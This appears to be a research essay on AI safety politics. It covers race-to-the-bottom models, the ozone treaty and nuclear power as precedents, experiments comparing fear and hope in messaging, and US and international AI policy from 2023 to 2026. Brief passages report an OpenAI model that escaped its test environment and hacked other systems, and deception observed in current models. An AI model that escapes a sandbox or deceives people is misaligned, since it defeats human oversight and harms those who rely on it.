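With two teams and a *μ* of 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 69% if the loser keeps 20% of the value. If the loser keeps 75% or more, both teams choose complete safety and the chance falls to zero. With five teams, the losers have to keep at least 90% for that to happen. Less enmity always lowers the risk in this model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They were surprised to find that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's skill. This is a problem because rivals usually need such information before they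 will trust an agreement.

Better safety techniques don't necessarily slow a race. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent from deploying AGI, and that selfish developers should accept even more. A new technique that makes a launch look acceptable to them sooner may not reduce the overall risk.

All these models simplify by treating catastrophe as a single event with a known probability and assuming that people weigh gains and losses evenly. The small racing model also leaves out the rival's safety work. If a rival who wins has skipped the extra year of work, waiting lowers the risk only in the 70% of cases where the cautious developer still finishes first. The gain from waiting then falls from 20 to 14, which is less than the expected loss of 15, so racing is again the better choice even when second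 place keeps 95%.

The models also assume that the winner will share as promised. A company with superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to force it to share, so the rivals would need an enforceable agreement before they knew who would win. The public could demand such an agreement because it is hopeful, or simply because it fears being left with nothing.

### The ozone treaty

In 1987, governments agreed to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from the sun's ultraviolet light. The agreement did not require a vision of a better world, as the best possible result was for the ozone layer to return to normal.

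The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, explains how the treaty came about. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. Americans soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most of them. Sunstein thinks people acted because skin cancer was easy to picture and spray cans were easy to give up. European governments resisted for years and accused the Americans of "scare-mongering". In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

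American officials also had an unusually strong economic case for the treaty. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would bring the United States $3,575 billion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. These projections run to 2165 and could easily be wrong, but the treaty's benefits would exceed its cost even if the agency had overestimated them 100-fold. Acting alone, the United States could still have expected $1,373 billion in benefits for the same cost.

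Fear worked in this case partly because people could do something useful about it. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* gives most of the credit to substitutes for CFCs. In 1980 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, patented a way to make the leading substitute. Americans ranked ozone only 14th among 28 environmental problems in a poll taken a few months after governments agreed the treaty. But that was a decade after the spray can ban, so the poll is little evidence of how alarmed people were before the ban. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* credits both public concern and substitutes, which fits the record better. The political scientist Karen Litfin, quoted by Dialogue Earth, calls it a chicken-and-egg problem, because companies wouldn't develop substitutes without the threat of regulation and many people wouldn't consider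 regulation without the promise of substitutes.

Some of those involved also stood to gain. Maxwell (1997) describes the alliance between DuPont and environmentalists as one of "the green and the greedy". According to MIT Technology Review, DuPont says it spent $500 million on substitutes in the years that followed. The treaty gave poorer countries extra time and a fund that began with $400 million. These arrangements resemble the shared prize in the racing model, although the people who benefited were optimistic about a market or a payment, not about the future in general.

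AI is a harder problem in two ways. A country that gave up CFCs lost very little, because substitutes worked for uses such as refrigeration, but nobody knows of a safe substitute that would do everything people hope for from superintelligence. The United States also gained from protecting the ozone layer whatever other countries did, while a country that slows its AI development alone may lose its lead. Climate change is a closer comparison on cost. Many people worried about it too, but influential studies found that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States more than the country would gain, and the Senate opposed the terms 95 to 0.

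A safety law may not need public enthusiasm to pass. Dialogue Earth cites Paul Burstein's study of 36 policies, which found that the US Congress followed public support only half the time. Public opinion had much more influence when people opposed an action. If this holds for AI, it may be enough that voters don't object to safety measures.

### Nuclear power

American officials were at first very optimistic about nuclear power. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". By 1979 the country had 72 working reactors, and companies had permits to build 92 more. That March, equipment faults and operators' mistakes badly damaged a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

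The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) put much of the blame on overconfidence. Reactors had run for years with no evidence that they had hurt any member of the public, and the belief that they were safe enough "grew into a conviction". Engineers had studied large pipe breaks in detail and assumed smaller failures needed less attention, but the accident began with such failures, which the operators misunderstood. Thirteen months earlier, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned that operators at another plant had wrongly turned off the emergency cooling during a similar incident. He asked for clear new instructions, but nobody sent them, and the operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake.

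This is good evidence that optimism can weaken caution, at least among the people who run and regulate a dangerous technology. AI developers could make the same error if they release many systems without a disaster and conclude that their tests work. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also found that detailed regulations could make plants less safe, because companies spent immense effort complying with them and treated compliance as safety. The commission wanted an "absorbing concern with safety", which a hopeful vision of cheap electricity was unlikely to produce.

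Fear after the Three Mile Island accident had good and bad effects. Within months, the nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants and improve operator training. But utilities ordered no new reactors for decades and burned coal that nuclear power could have replaced. Coal pollution kills far more people than nuclear power does for the same amount of electricity. People who worry about blanket bans on AI can fairly cite this harm.

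Fear was only one cause of nuclear power's decline. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, construction costs were already rising, demand for electricity was growing more slowly, and utilities had begun cancelling reactor orders. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. More public optimism might not have saved the industry, since its own overconfidence helped cause the accident that frightened people. The accident released little radiation, so engineers had a chance to correct their mistakes, but AI developers can't count on their first serious accident being as mild.

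## Do warnings or hopeful messages do more to move people?

Warnings usually persuade people a little, and they work better when people also hear about a remedy they believe in. Most of the evidence comes from health campaigns. Researchers have run far fewer experiments on AI, and most of those measured how worried people became, not whether they would support a safety law. Studies of hopeful messages are hard to compare because some test hope that safety measures will work and others test excitement about AI itself.

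### When fear leads to action

The communication researcher Kim Witte set out the best-known theory of fear appeals, the extended parallel process model, in 1992. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they then judge efficacy, or whether the recommended action would help.

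People try to control the danger if they think the action would help, but try to control their fear if they think nothing would. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* describes this distinction as the core of the theory. To control their fear, people may avoid the subject, deny the threat or decide that the speaker is exaggerating. For example, a father who reads that AI could escape human control might phone his senator if a bill on testing AI models is coming up and he thinks the tests would work. If he can't see what anyone could do, he may tell himself it's science fiction.

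*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 comparisons from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals had a modest effect, moving a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. If you picked at random one person who saw the more frightening message and one who didn't, the first would score higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

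These results support only part of the theory. Messages with a statement about efficacy worked better, as Witte would expect, but messages without one didn't backfire. Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones, which counts against the popular idea that people shut down when a warning is too alarming.

*Threatening communication*, another re-analysis of fear appeal research, applied a stricter test and reached a less favourable conclusion. It included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and then measured what people did. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and higher efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (by 0.71). The difference between these figures suggests that people who got a weak threat and a good remedy did about 0.4 standard deviations better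 than people who got a strong threat and a poor remedy. So a campaigner with time to explain only one of the two should probably explain the remedy.

Six studies are not many, and researchers still disagree about whether a warning without a remedy is useless or just weaker. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces the wider dispute over fear appeals back decades and notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. But both analyses found that adding a remedy helps.

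The average of 0.29 also has important limits. Only 71 of the 248 comparisons measured whether anyone felt afraid. The rest compared people who saw more frightening material with people who saw less frightening material. Co-author Dolores Albarracín advised against relying on fear alone and said that teaching people the skills they need would usually work better, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). Fear appeals also worked better for one-time actions, such as getting a vaccination, than for ones people have to repeat. If that applies to politics, a warning might get someone to sign a petition but not to attend meetings for two years.

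Attitudes are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

### Three meanings of a hopeful message

Health researchers usually test the effect of hope by comparing *gain-framed* messages, which describe the benefits of doing something, with *loss-framed* messages, which describe the disadvantages of not doing it. "Quit smoking and your lungs will recover" is gain-framed, and "keep smoking and you may lose your voice" is loss-framed.

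In 2012 the psychologists Kristel Gallagher and John Updegraff combined 94 published studies comparing gain-framed and loss-framed health messages. Gain-framed messages were better at encouraging preventive behaviour such as exercising, quitting smoking and protecting the skin from the sun. But the advantage was tiny, with a correlation of about 0.08, and *Concrete Messages Increase Healthy Eating Preferences* questions whether either frame changes behaviour consistently. Gallagher and Updegraff found no reliable difference for behaviour that detects disease, such as cancer screening, or for attitudes and intentions, which are the closest thing in health research to support for a law.

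*Promoting the Avoidance of High-Calorie Snacks* gives the usual reason for expecting messages about prevention and detection to work differently. Exercise feels safe, but a screening test feels risky because it may bring bad news. People tend to avoid risks when thinking about gains and accept more risk when thinking about losses, so messages about gains should work better for exercise and messages about losses should work better for screening. The evidence is shaky even for exercise. *The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity attitudes* combined eight studies of behaviour with 1,110 participants and found that gain-framed messages did better by 0.15 standard deviations, but the margin of error included zero.

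It isn't obvious whether an AI safety law counts as prevention or detection. A limit on how fast companies develop AI resembles prevention, while compulsory testing for dangerous abilities resembles detection. A bigger problem with applying this research to visions of the future is that a gain-framed health message describes the benefits of the action it recommends, whereas a positive vision of AI usually describes the benefits of AI rather than those of a safety law.

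| Hopeful message | Example | What it gives people a reason to want |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-framed | "If inspectors test AI models before release, your savings will be safer from hackers." | The tests |
| Efficacy statement | "These tests catch dangerous models, and your senator votes on them next month." | The tests, and a phone call to the senator |
| Positive vision | "By 2040, AI will have cured most cancers." | AI, perhaps as soon as possible |

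We can't infer much about the third message from evidence for either of the first two, because the promise of a cure can be a reason to hurry as well as a reason to be careful.

### What gloomy climate messages did

The largest relevant experiment, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One intervention was meant to produce negative emotions, another told people how many scientists agree about climate change, and a third asked them to write a letter to someone in a future generation.

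The researchers then measured participants' belief in climate change, their support for policies such as carbon taxes, their willingness to share a fact about climate change on social media, and how many pages of a dull number-checking task they completed. The team paid for a real tree for each completed page.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Difference from the control group |
|---|---|---|
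| Belief, from 0 to 100 | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3 points higher |
| Policy support, from 0 to 100 | The letter to a future generation | 2.6 points higher |
| Willingness to share | Negative emotions | 12.1% higher |
| Pages completed, from 0 to 8 | None | No improvement |

The gloomy material was by far the best at getting people to share information, but people who saw it planted fewer trees than the control group. The letter also reduced tree planting, even though it increased policy support the most. This may be partly because the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five interventions increased planting, but the gloomy material and the letter did not.

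Gloom therefore seems to work when judged by shares but to backfire when judged by trees planted. Support for a law is probably closest to the policy measure, on which every intervention either helped slightly or made no clear difference. Of the 11 interventions, the letter may be the closest to a positive vision because it makes people think about those who will live in the future, but it could just as easily work through guilt.

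The best-known evidence that dire climate messages backfire comes from two much smaller experiments, with 97 and 45 participants, which Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published in 2011. In the first, university students read an article about global warming that ended with either catastrophe or possible solutions. Those who believed strongly that the world is fair became more sceptical about global warming after the catastrophic ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one.

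Those samples are too small to show reliably how a message's effect differs between types of people. Vlasceanu and colleagues, who included Willer, didn't repeat the experiment exactly, but they had about 5,000 people in each group, and their gloomy material did not reduce average support for climate policy. That material could still have put off some people while persuading others.

Different kinds of fear may also have different effects. In a British survey of 418 people, those who felt fearful about climate change supported climate policies more than others did, while those who felt dread supported them less. This fits Witte's theory if dread is fear without a remedy. But the survey measured people's feelings without trying to change them, so it can't show that dread caused the lower support.

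### Experiments on AI

The most careful AI study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Its three experiments, run between February and June 2024, included 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction to the story, on one of three topics: existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

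The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

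This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even if the public can worry about two things at once, warnings about the far future could still affect which problems institutions study, fund and regulate.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policies and invited some to sign a petition for responsible AI. Their article focuses on distraction, so it doesn't report whether hopeful or frightening headlines changed those answers. Their published data could be a starting point for anyone who wants to know how messages affect support for safety measures.

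A graduate student's experiment, partly paid for by Lightspeed Grants, comes closer to comparing fear with hope. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article described only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and a third moved from fear to hope. The results depended on the question:

- **How big is the risk?** The frightening article had the largest effect. The share of people who called the risk extremely high was 9% after reading it and 2% in the control group.
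- **Should a federal agency regulate AI?** All three articles increased support. The hopeful one did best, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be chance.
- **Should developers pause some work for six months?** The frightening article increased support most. People who felt more hopeful supported a pause less.

The hopeful article seems to have worked partly by persuading people that regulation would be effective, as Witte's theory predicts. It offered hope of solving the problem and didn't promise cures or wealth. The student wrote only one article for each condition and tested many outcomes without firm predictions, so other articles might well give different results. Still, the findings suggest that people who want a regulator and people who want a pause may need different messages.

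Other studies also found that warnings increase concern, but their designs are weaker. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, and stories about one identifiable victim increased it more than statistics did, apparently because readers found them more vivid. A story about AI curing one patient, such as the invented bus driver Denise Kowalski, might have the same advantage over statistics, but the study tested only harms.

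*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion about extinction from AI. The median estimate of the risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their minds more. But people who choose to attend such an event are unusual, as the starting median of 50% shows, and the survey had no comparison group.

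*Effective AI Outreach* describes a small pilot in which people read about catastrophic risks for about three minutes. Afterwards, 80% said they supported federal AI rules more than before. Asking people whether a text has changed their minds encourages them to say yes, so this figure is nearly worthless as a measure of persuasion.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between policy packages that varied at random. They generally preferred safety to innovation, most strongly if they already thought AI was risky. But making other people more afraid might not make them want safer policies, because a general distrust of companies could lead someone both to fear AI and to want it regulated.

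### Which warnings work best?

Groups that want to build public support for AI safety have mostly compared one warning with another. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 American adults in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risks.

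In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. A typical participant saw each message three or four times. Having to choose kept participants from calling everything important, as people usually do. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last overall.

The ranking is useful to someone choosing between these themes, but it doesn't show that warnings about extinction fail. Without a control group, we can't tell whether the last-placed message was ineffective or just less compelling than the others. People were also judging messages, and may be poor at predicting which ones would get them to write to a politician. Focus groups gave a reason to doubt even the top-ranked message, about jobs, because people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They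 thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail because people defend themselves against reminders of death, though they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. Health research offers little support either. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from one psychological theory about messages that mention death, and found support for none of them. A simpler explanation is that people find it easier to imagine losing a job than the end of humanity.

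In a British trial, a different message worked best, but human extinction again worked worst. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a group that studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harm scored 100 on an index of that willingness, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab had earlier asked donors for $52,750 to run experiments of this kind in Britain and the United States.

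The American test had no environmental messages, so the two studies don't contradict each other. If it had included them, jobs might have come second to electricity bills and water use in the United States too. The British trial is stronger evidence because it assigned the messages at random and included a real action, signing a petition. But the petition figure covers all participants, so it doesn't show which message produced the signatures.

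Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. If that finding holds up, comparing fear with hope may miss the most important emotion. People usually get angry with someone, such as a company that raises their electricity bill, and it's harder to be angry about an accident that hasn't happened. But the trial randomised what people read, not how they felt, and people who were already politically active may get angry more easily.

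A message can also lead people to demand the wrong measure. A mother worried about her son's AI companion may call for age checks, which would do nothing to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. Trippenbach and colleagues hope she would also support independent audits and testing before release, which could reduce both dangers. They admit that campaigns about everyday harms might instead achieve little beyond parental controls.

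One way round this is to give several warnings in sequence. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turning to future catastrophes. Engagious reports that this order worked with all four groups. Focus groups are good for finding out what people dislike or misunderstand, but they are too small to estimate how many voters a message would persuade.

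FrameWorks Institute, which advises nonprofits on how to talk about social problems, would avoid both doom and optimism. According to its *Framing Social Implications of AI Toolkit* (2026), both make it hard to see that people build AI and can decide how it works. Telling people that AI's future isn't inevitable is a kind of efficacy message, because it implies that they can change it. This may appeal to Americans who think the wrong people are in charge of AI. However, the toolkit is meant to help with social change in general, including fairness and inequality, and a message that suits those causes may not suit laws against rare disasters.

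Small changes in a policy question can matter as much as any of these messages. In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute found that support for government oversight of AI ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how it described the oversight. Support was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, which is close to what many safety researchers want. The descriptions differed in substance as well as tone, so framing can't explain the whole 19-point gap.

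### Why health and climate research may not apply to AI

Some writers on AI safety use health and climate research to argue that the public needs more hopeful stories about AI. They say that most climate news describes disasters, which leads to guilt, denial and disengagement, while health messages that emphasize the benefits of acting persuade people to exercise and stop smoking. They conclude that more stories about AI tutors, new drugs and better harvests should increase support for AI safety.

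A serious weakness of this argument is that losses hurt more than gains please, which suggests that warnings should work better than promises. Its supporters reply that the laboratory bets used to show this have small stakes and known odds, unlike the risk of extinction. That is a fair objection, but it also applies to health messages, since a smoker faces a familiar danger with fairly well-known odds and can reduce it by changing their own behaviour.

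Research on health and climate messages doesn't support the conclusion that hopeful messages would do more than warnings to build support for AI regulation. In the health research, messages about the benefits of acting had only a tiny advantage over messages about the harms of not acting, and no advantage in changing attitudes. In the climate research, gloomy messages increased sharing and did not reduce support for policy. Hopeful stories about AI tutors might also make people like AI more without making them more supportive of regulating it.

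The case for adding hopeful stories to warnings is more modest, and easier to defend, than the case for replacing warnings with them. People who have heard both might want to protect a good future as well as avoid a bad one. None of the experiments described here tested how that combination affects support for safety laws.

Personal health and public policy differ in ways that make any prediction uncertain. A woman who takes a pill every day lowers her own risk, but her support for an AI law changes almost nothing unless millions of others support it too and Congress acts. A health message usually has to persuade her only about the pill and herself, while to feel that supporting the law is worthwhile, she has to believe in the law, other voters and the government.

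Support for regulation also has less room to grow than the priority voters give to AI. Suppose a message about AI moved people by 0.29 standard deviations, the average in the health research, and that attitudes follow a bell curve. Support for independent safety standards would rise from 86% to about 91%, while the share of voters who put AI among their two most important issues would rise from 6% to about 10%. A senator would hardly notice the first change but might notice the second. Message tests that measure only support for regulation are therefore tracking the attitude that least needs to improve.

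Experiments also test a single exposure to a message that people have been hearing for years. By 2024 Hoes and Gilardi's control group had probably seen plenty of headlines about AI and extinction, so the experiment measured the effect of five more. It can't show how people would feel if the warnings of 2023 had never happened. Constant warnings could slowly wear people out, or they could keep people thinking about a subject they would otherwise forget. Outside experiments, opponents can also reply, and a frightening article may persuade people less if they then see an advertisement calling it hysterical.

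Participants in most of these studies read an unfamiliar article or a short message, so the results may not hold when people hear a pitch from an AI executive they distrust.

### The missing experiment

The most useful experiment would vary warnings, positive visions and remedies separately. Each participant would read a short text that did or didn't include each of these:

- a warning, such as a description of how an AI system could help someone start an epidemic;
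- a positive vision, such as an account of cancer treatment in 2040;
- a remedy, such as a bill that requires independent testing, with evidence that the tests work and a way to support it.

This makes eight combinations, including a text on an unrelated subject for people who get none of the three. The researchers would ask about a particular safety law and state its drawback, such as a year's delay to new medical AI. They would ask separately whether people wanted AI development to speed up. Then they would offer participants a chance to take a real action, such as writing to a member of Congress, and contact everyone again six months later. Half the participants could see the text attributed to an AI executive and half to an independent scientist.

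Such a study could show whether a positive vision makes people want safer AI or just more AI. It could also show whether the vision strengthens or weakens a warning, which is the main point on which Altman's and Amodei's approaches differ.

Such a study would have to be large. If adding a positive vision changed the effect of a warning by 0.1 standard deviations, about a third of the average effect of a fear appeal, researchers would need about 12,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is more than in all three of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments combined. They would need to recruit even more to allow for those who don't answer six months later.

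## What have alarm and optimism done to AI politics since 2023?

In January 2026, Dario Amodei blamed some of the loudest warnings about AI for a backlash against safety rules. The political record only partly supports this claim, because a new president, industry lobbying and economic competition explain most of what happened. Public hostility to AI became a force in American politics during 2026, but so far it has led to restrictions on many more data centres than AI models.

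### The gains of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training projects for six months. None of the leading companies did. In May their heads signed the statement about extinction, and governments then acted quickly:

- **July 2023:** Seven AI companies promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models before release.
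- **October 2023:** President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government.
- **November 2023:** At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed with the European Union that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test models.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish plans for handling severe risks.

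The warnings probably helped bring about the Bletchley summit, which Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced about a week after the extinction statement. But ChatGPT had come out only six months earlier, so ministers had reason to think about AI anyway.

Very little of this was binding. A company can usually break a voluntary promise without penalty, and a president can cancel a predecessor's order in a day. The European Union did pass a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024. The European Commission had proposed it in 2021, well before the alarm, but legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

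### The turn to opportunity

Safety advocates suffered their first big defeat in September 2024, when California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have allowed the state to sue them over catastrophic harm.

Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024 and cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day in office. Three weeks later, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. The names of these meetings changed too, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

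Both governments also renamed their safety institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute. The American one has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale. In July 2025 Trump published an AI plan subtitled "Winning the Race". Under the plan, the government would still test frontier models for national security risks, so his administration had not given up on safety work altogether.

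### Did sensational warnings cause the turn?

Amodei wrote that a backlash was clearly inevitable even in 2023–2024, and that the issue would become "culturally polarized and therefore gridlocked". He disliked the extreme demands some people were making, but didn't name anyone. A likely example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in Time, which said governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban.

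Opponents of regulation used the warnings as an argument. Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk" among his enemies in October 2023. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulations that suited it. But Sacks's accusation also counts against Amodei's view, because Anthropic's warnings are the sober kind that he recommends. If opponents attack careful warnings as well as wild ones, a calmer tone in 2023 might not have prevented much of the backlash.

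Trump's victory is the simplest explanation for the federal reversal. Biden's AI order was one of nearly 80 orders and memoranda that Trump cancelled on the same day, and most had nothing to do with AI. Republicans had already promised to repeal the AI order in their 2024 platform. They objected that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, which is different from objecting that it exaggerated the danger.

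The change of president can't explain the veto of SB 1047, because Governor Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it before the election. A Democratic legislature had passed the bill over the opposition of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen's firm and several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi. Newsom argued that a law covering only the most expensive models might give people a false sense of security, since smaller ones could be dangerous too. He said he agreed with the bill's supporters about not waiting for a catastrophe. Industry pressure fits the veto better than a backlash against warnings of doom, though Newsom may not have given all his reasons.

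Economic competition best explains the outcome of the Paris summit. President Macron of France used the summit to announce about €109 billion of AI investment, and Britain's Labour government also wanted AI to bring growth. Neither belonged to Trump's political movement. Fear of China mattered as well, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, on the day Trump took office. That release can't have caused the cancellation of Biden's order, but it made later appeals to win the AI race more persuasive.

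Amodei has since offered another explanation, which suggests that the early warnings failed partly because of their timing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, he wrote that AI used to look like "a much more mundane technology" to anyone judging it by what it could do at the time, which made it hard to convince politicians to regulate it. He admits that good rules would have been difficult to write even if politicians had wanted them, because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take.

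The warnings may have made the turn easier by giving opponents something to mock. But Amodei gives no reason to think that Trump, Newsom and Macron would have acted differently after calmer warnings, so he hasn't shown that the warnings made the turn inevitable.

His prediction of polarisation has been less accurate than his prediction of a backlash. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, wrote the FRONTIER Act, the leading federal safety bill of 2026. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes a September conference on AI that brought together Sanders, a socialist senator, and Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Ordinary Democrats and Republicans also differ less about AI than about most political subjects. Politicians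 are divided more sharply over whether to restrain the industry or help it grow, and each party has members on both sides.

### The laws that passed anyway

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, protects employees who report dangers, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Amodei also lists Illinois's SB 315, from early 2026, among the transparency bills that Anthropic helped pass.

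These laws passed while the federal government was talking mostly about opportunity, so the backlash did not produce complete gridlock. Their passage supports Amodei's advice to ask for limited rules first. But they require much less of companies than SB 1047 would have. A developer can still release a dangerous model if it publishes an inadequate plan and follows it.

Amodei now thinks transparency isn't enough. He wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He changed his mind because he thinks Mythos proved that AI has become a matter of national security, which suggests that evidence of danger can win support for stricter rules when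 years of warnings have failed to.

The Trump administration has also moved toward a larger government role in AI, though not consistently. An executive order, which Amodei welcomed, expanded that role somewhat. The White House has since backed a voluntary accord that recommends placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and has agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Yet in September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

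### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a joint statement. It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later had 1,171. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) begins with the hope that AI could create "a dramatically better future". It warns that companies may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI deliberately. This is a modest request, since the signers did not ask for an actual slowdown.

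Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly because AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer. His plan had three steps: companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic governments would work with the industry to set the pace, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while continuing to restrict its access to chips.

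Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. He accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down at all. Some of the people most worried about AI asked nearly the same thing. Daniel Kokotajlo complained that Amodei seemed to be waiting for others when he should lead. The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Rivals that agree to slow down together also risk breaking competition law, which is a good reason to involve the government. Neither risk prevents one company from taking a small step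 by itself.

### A proposed ban

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest AI bill so far. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

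The bill aims directly at catastrophic risk, but it is uncertain how much it would ban. It also prohibits systems with certain "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans. Amodei reports that developers have seen deception in existing models, so a strict reading might outlaw AI that people use today, while a looser one would leave the new department to decide how much deception to allow.

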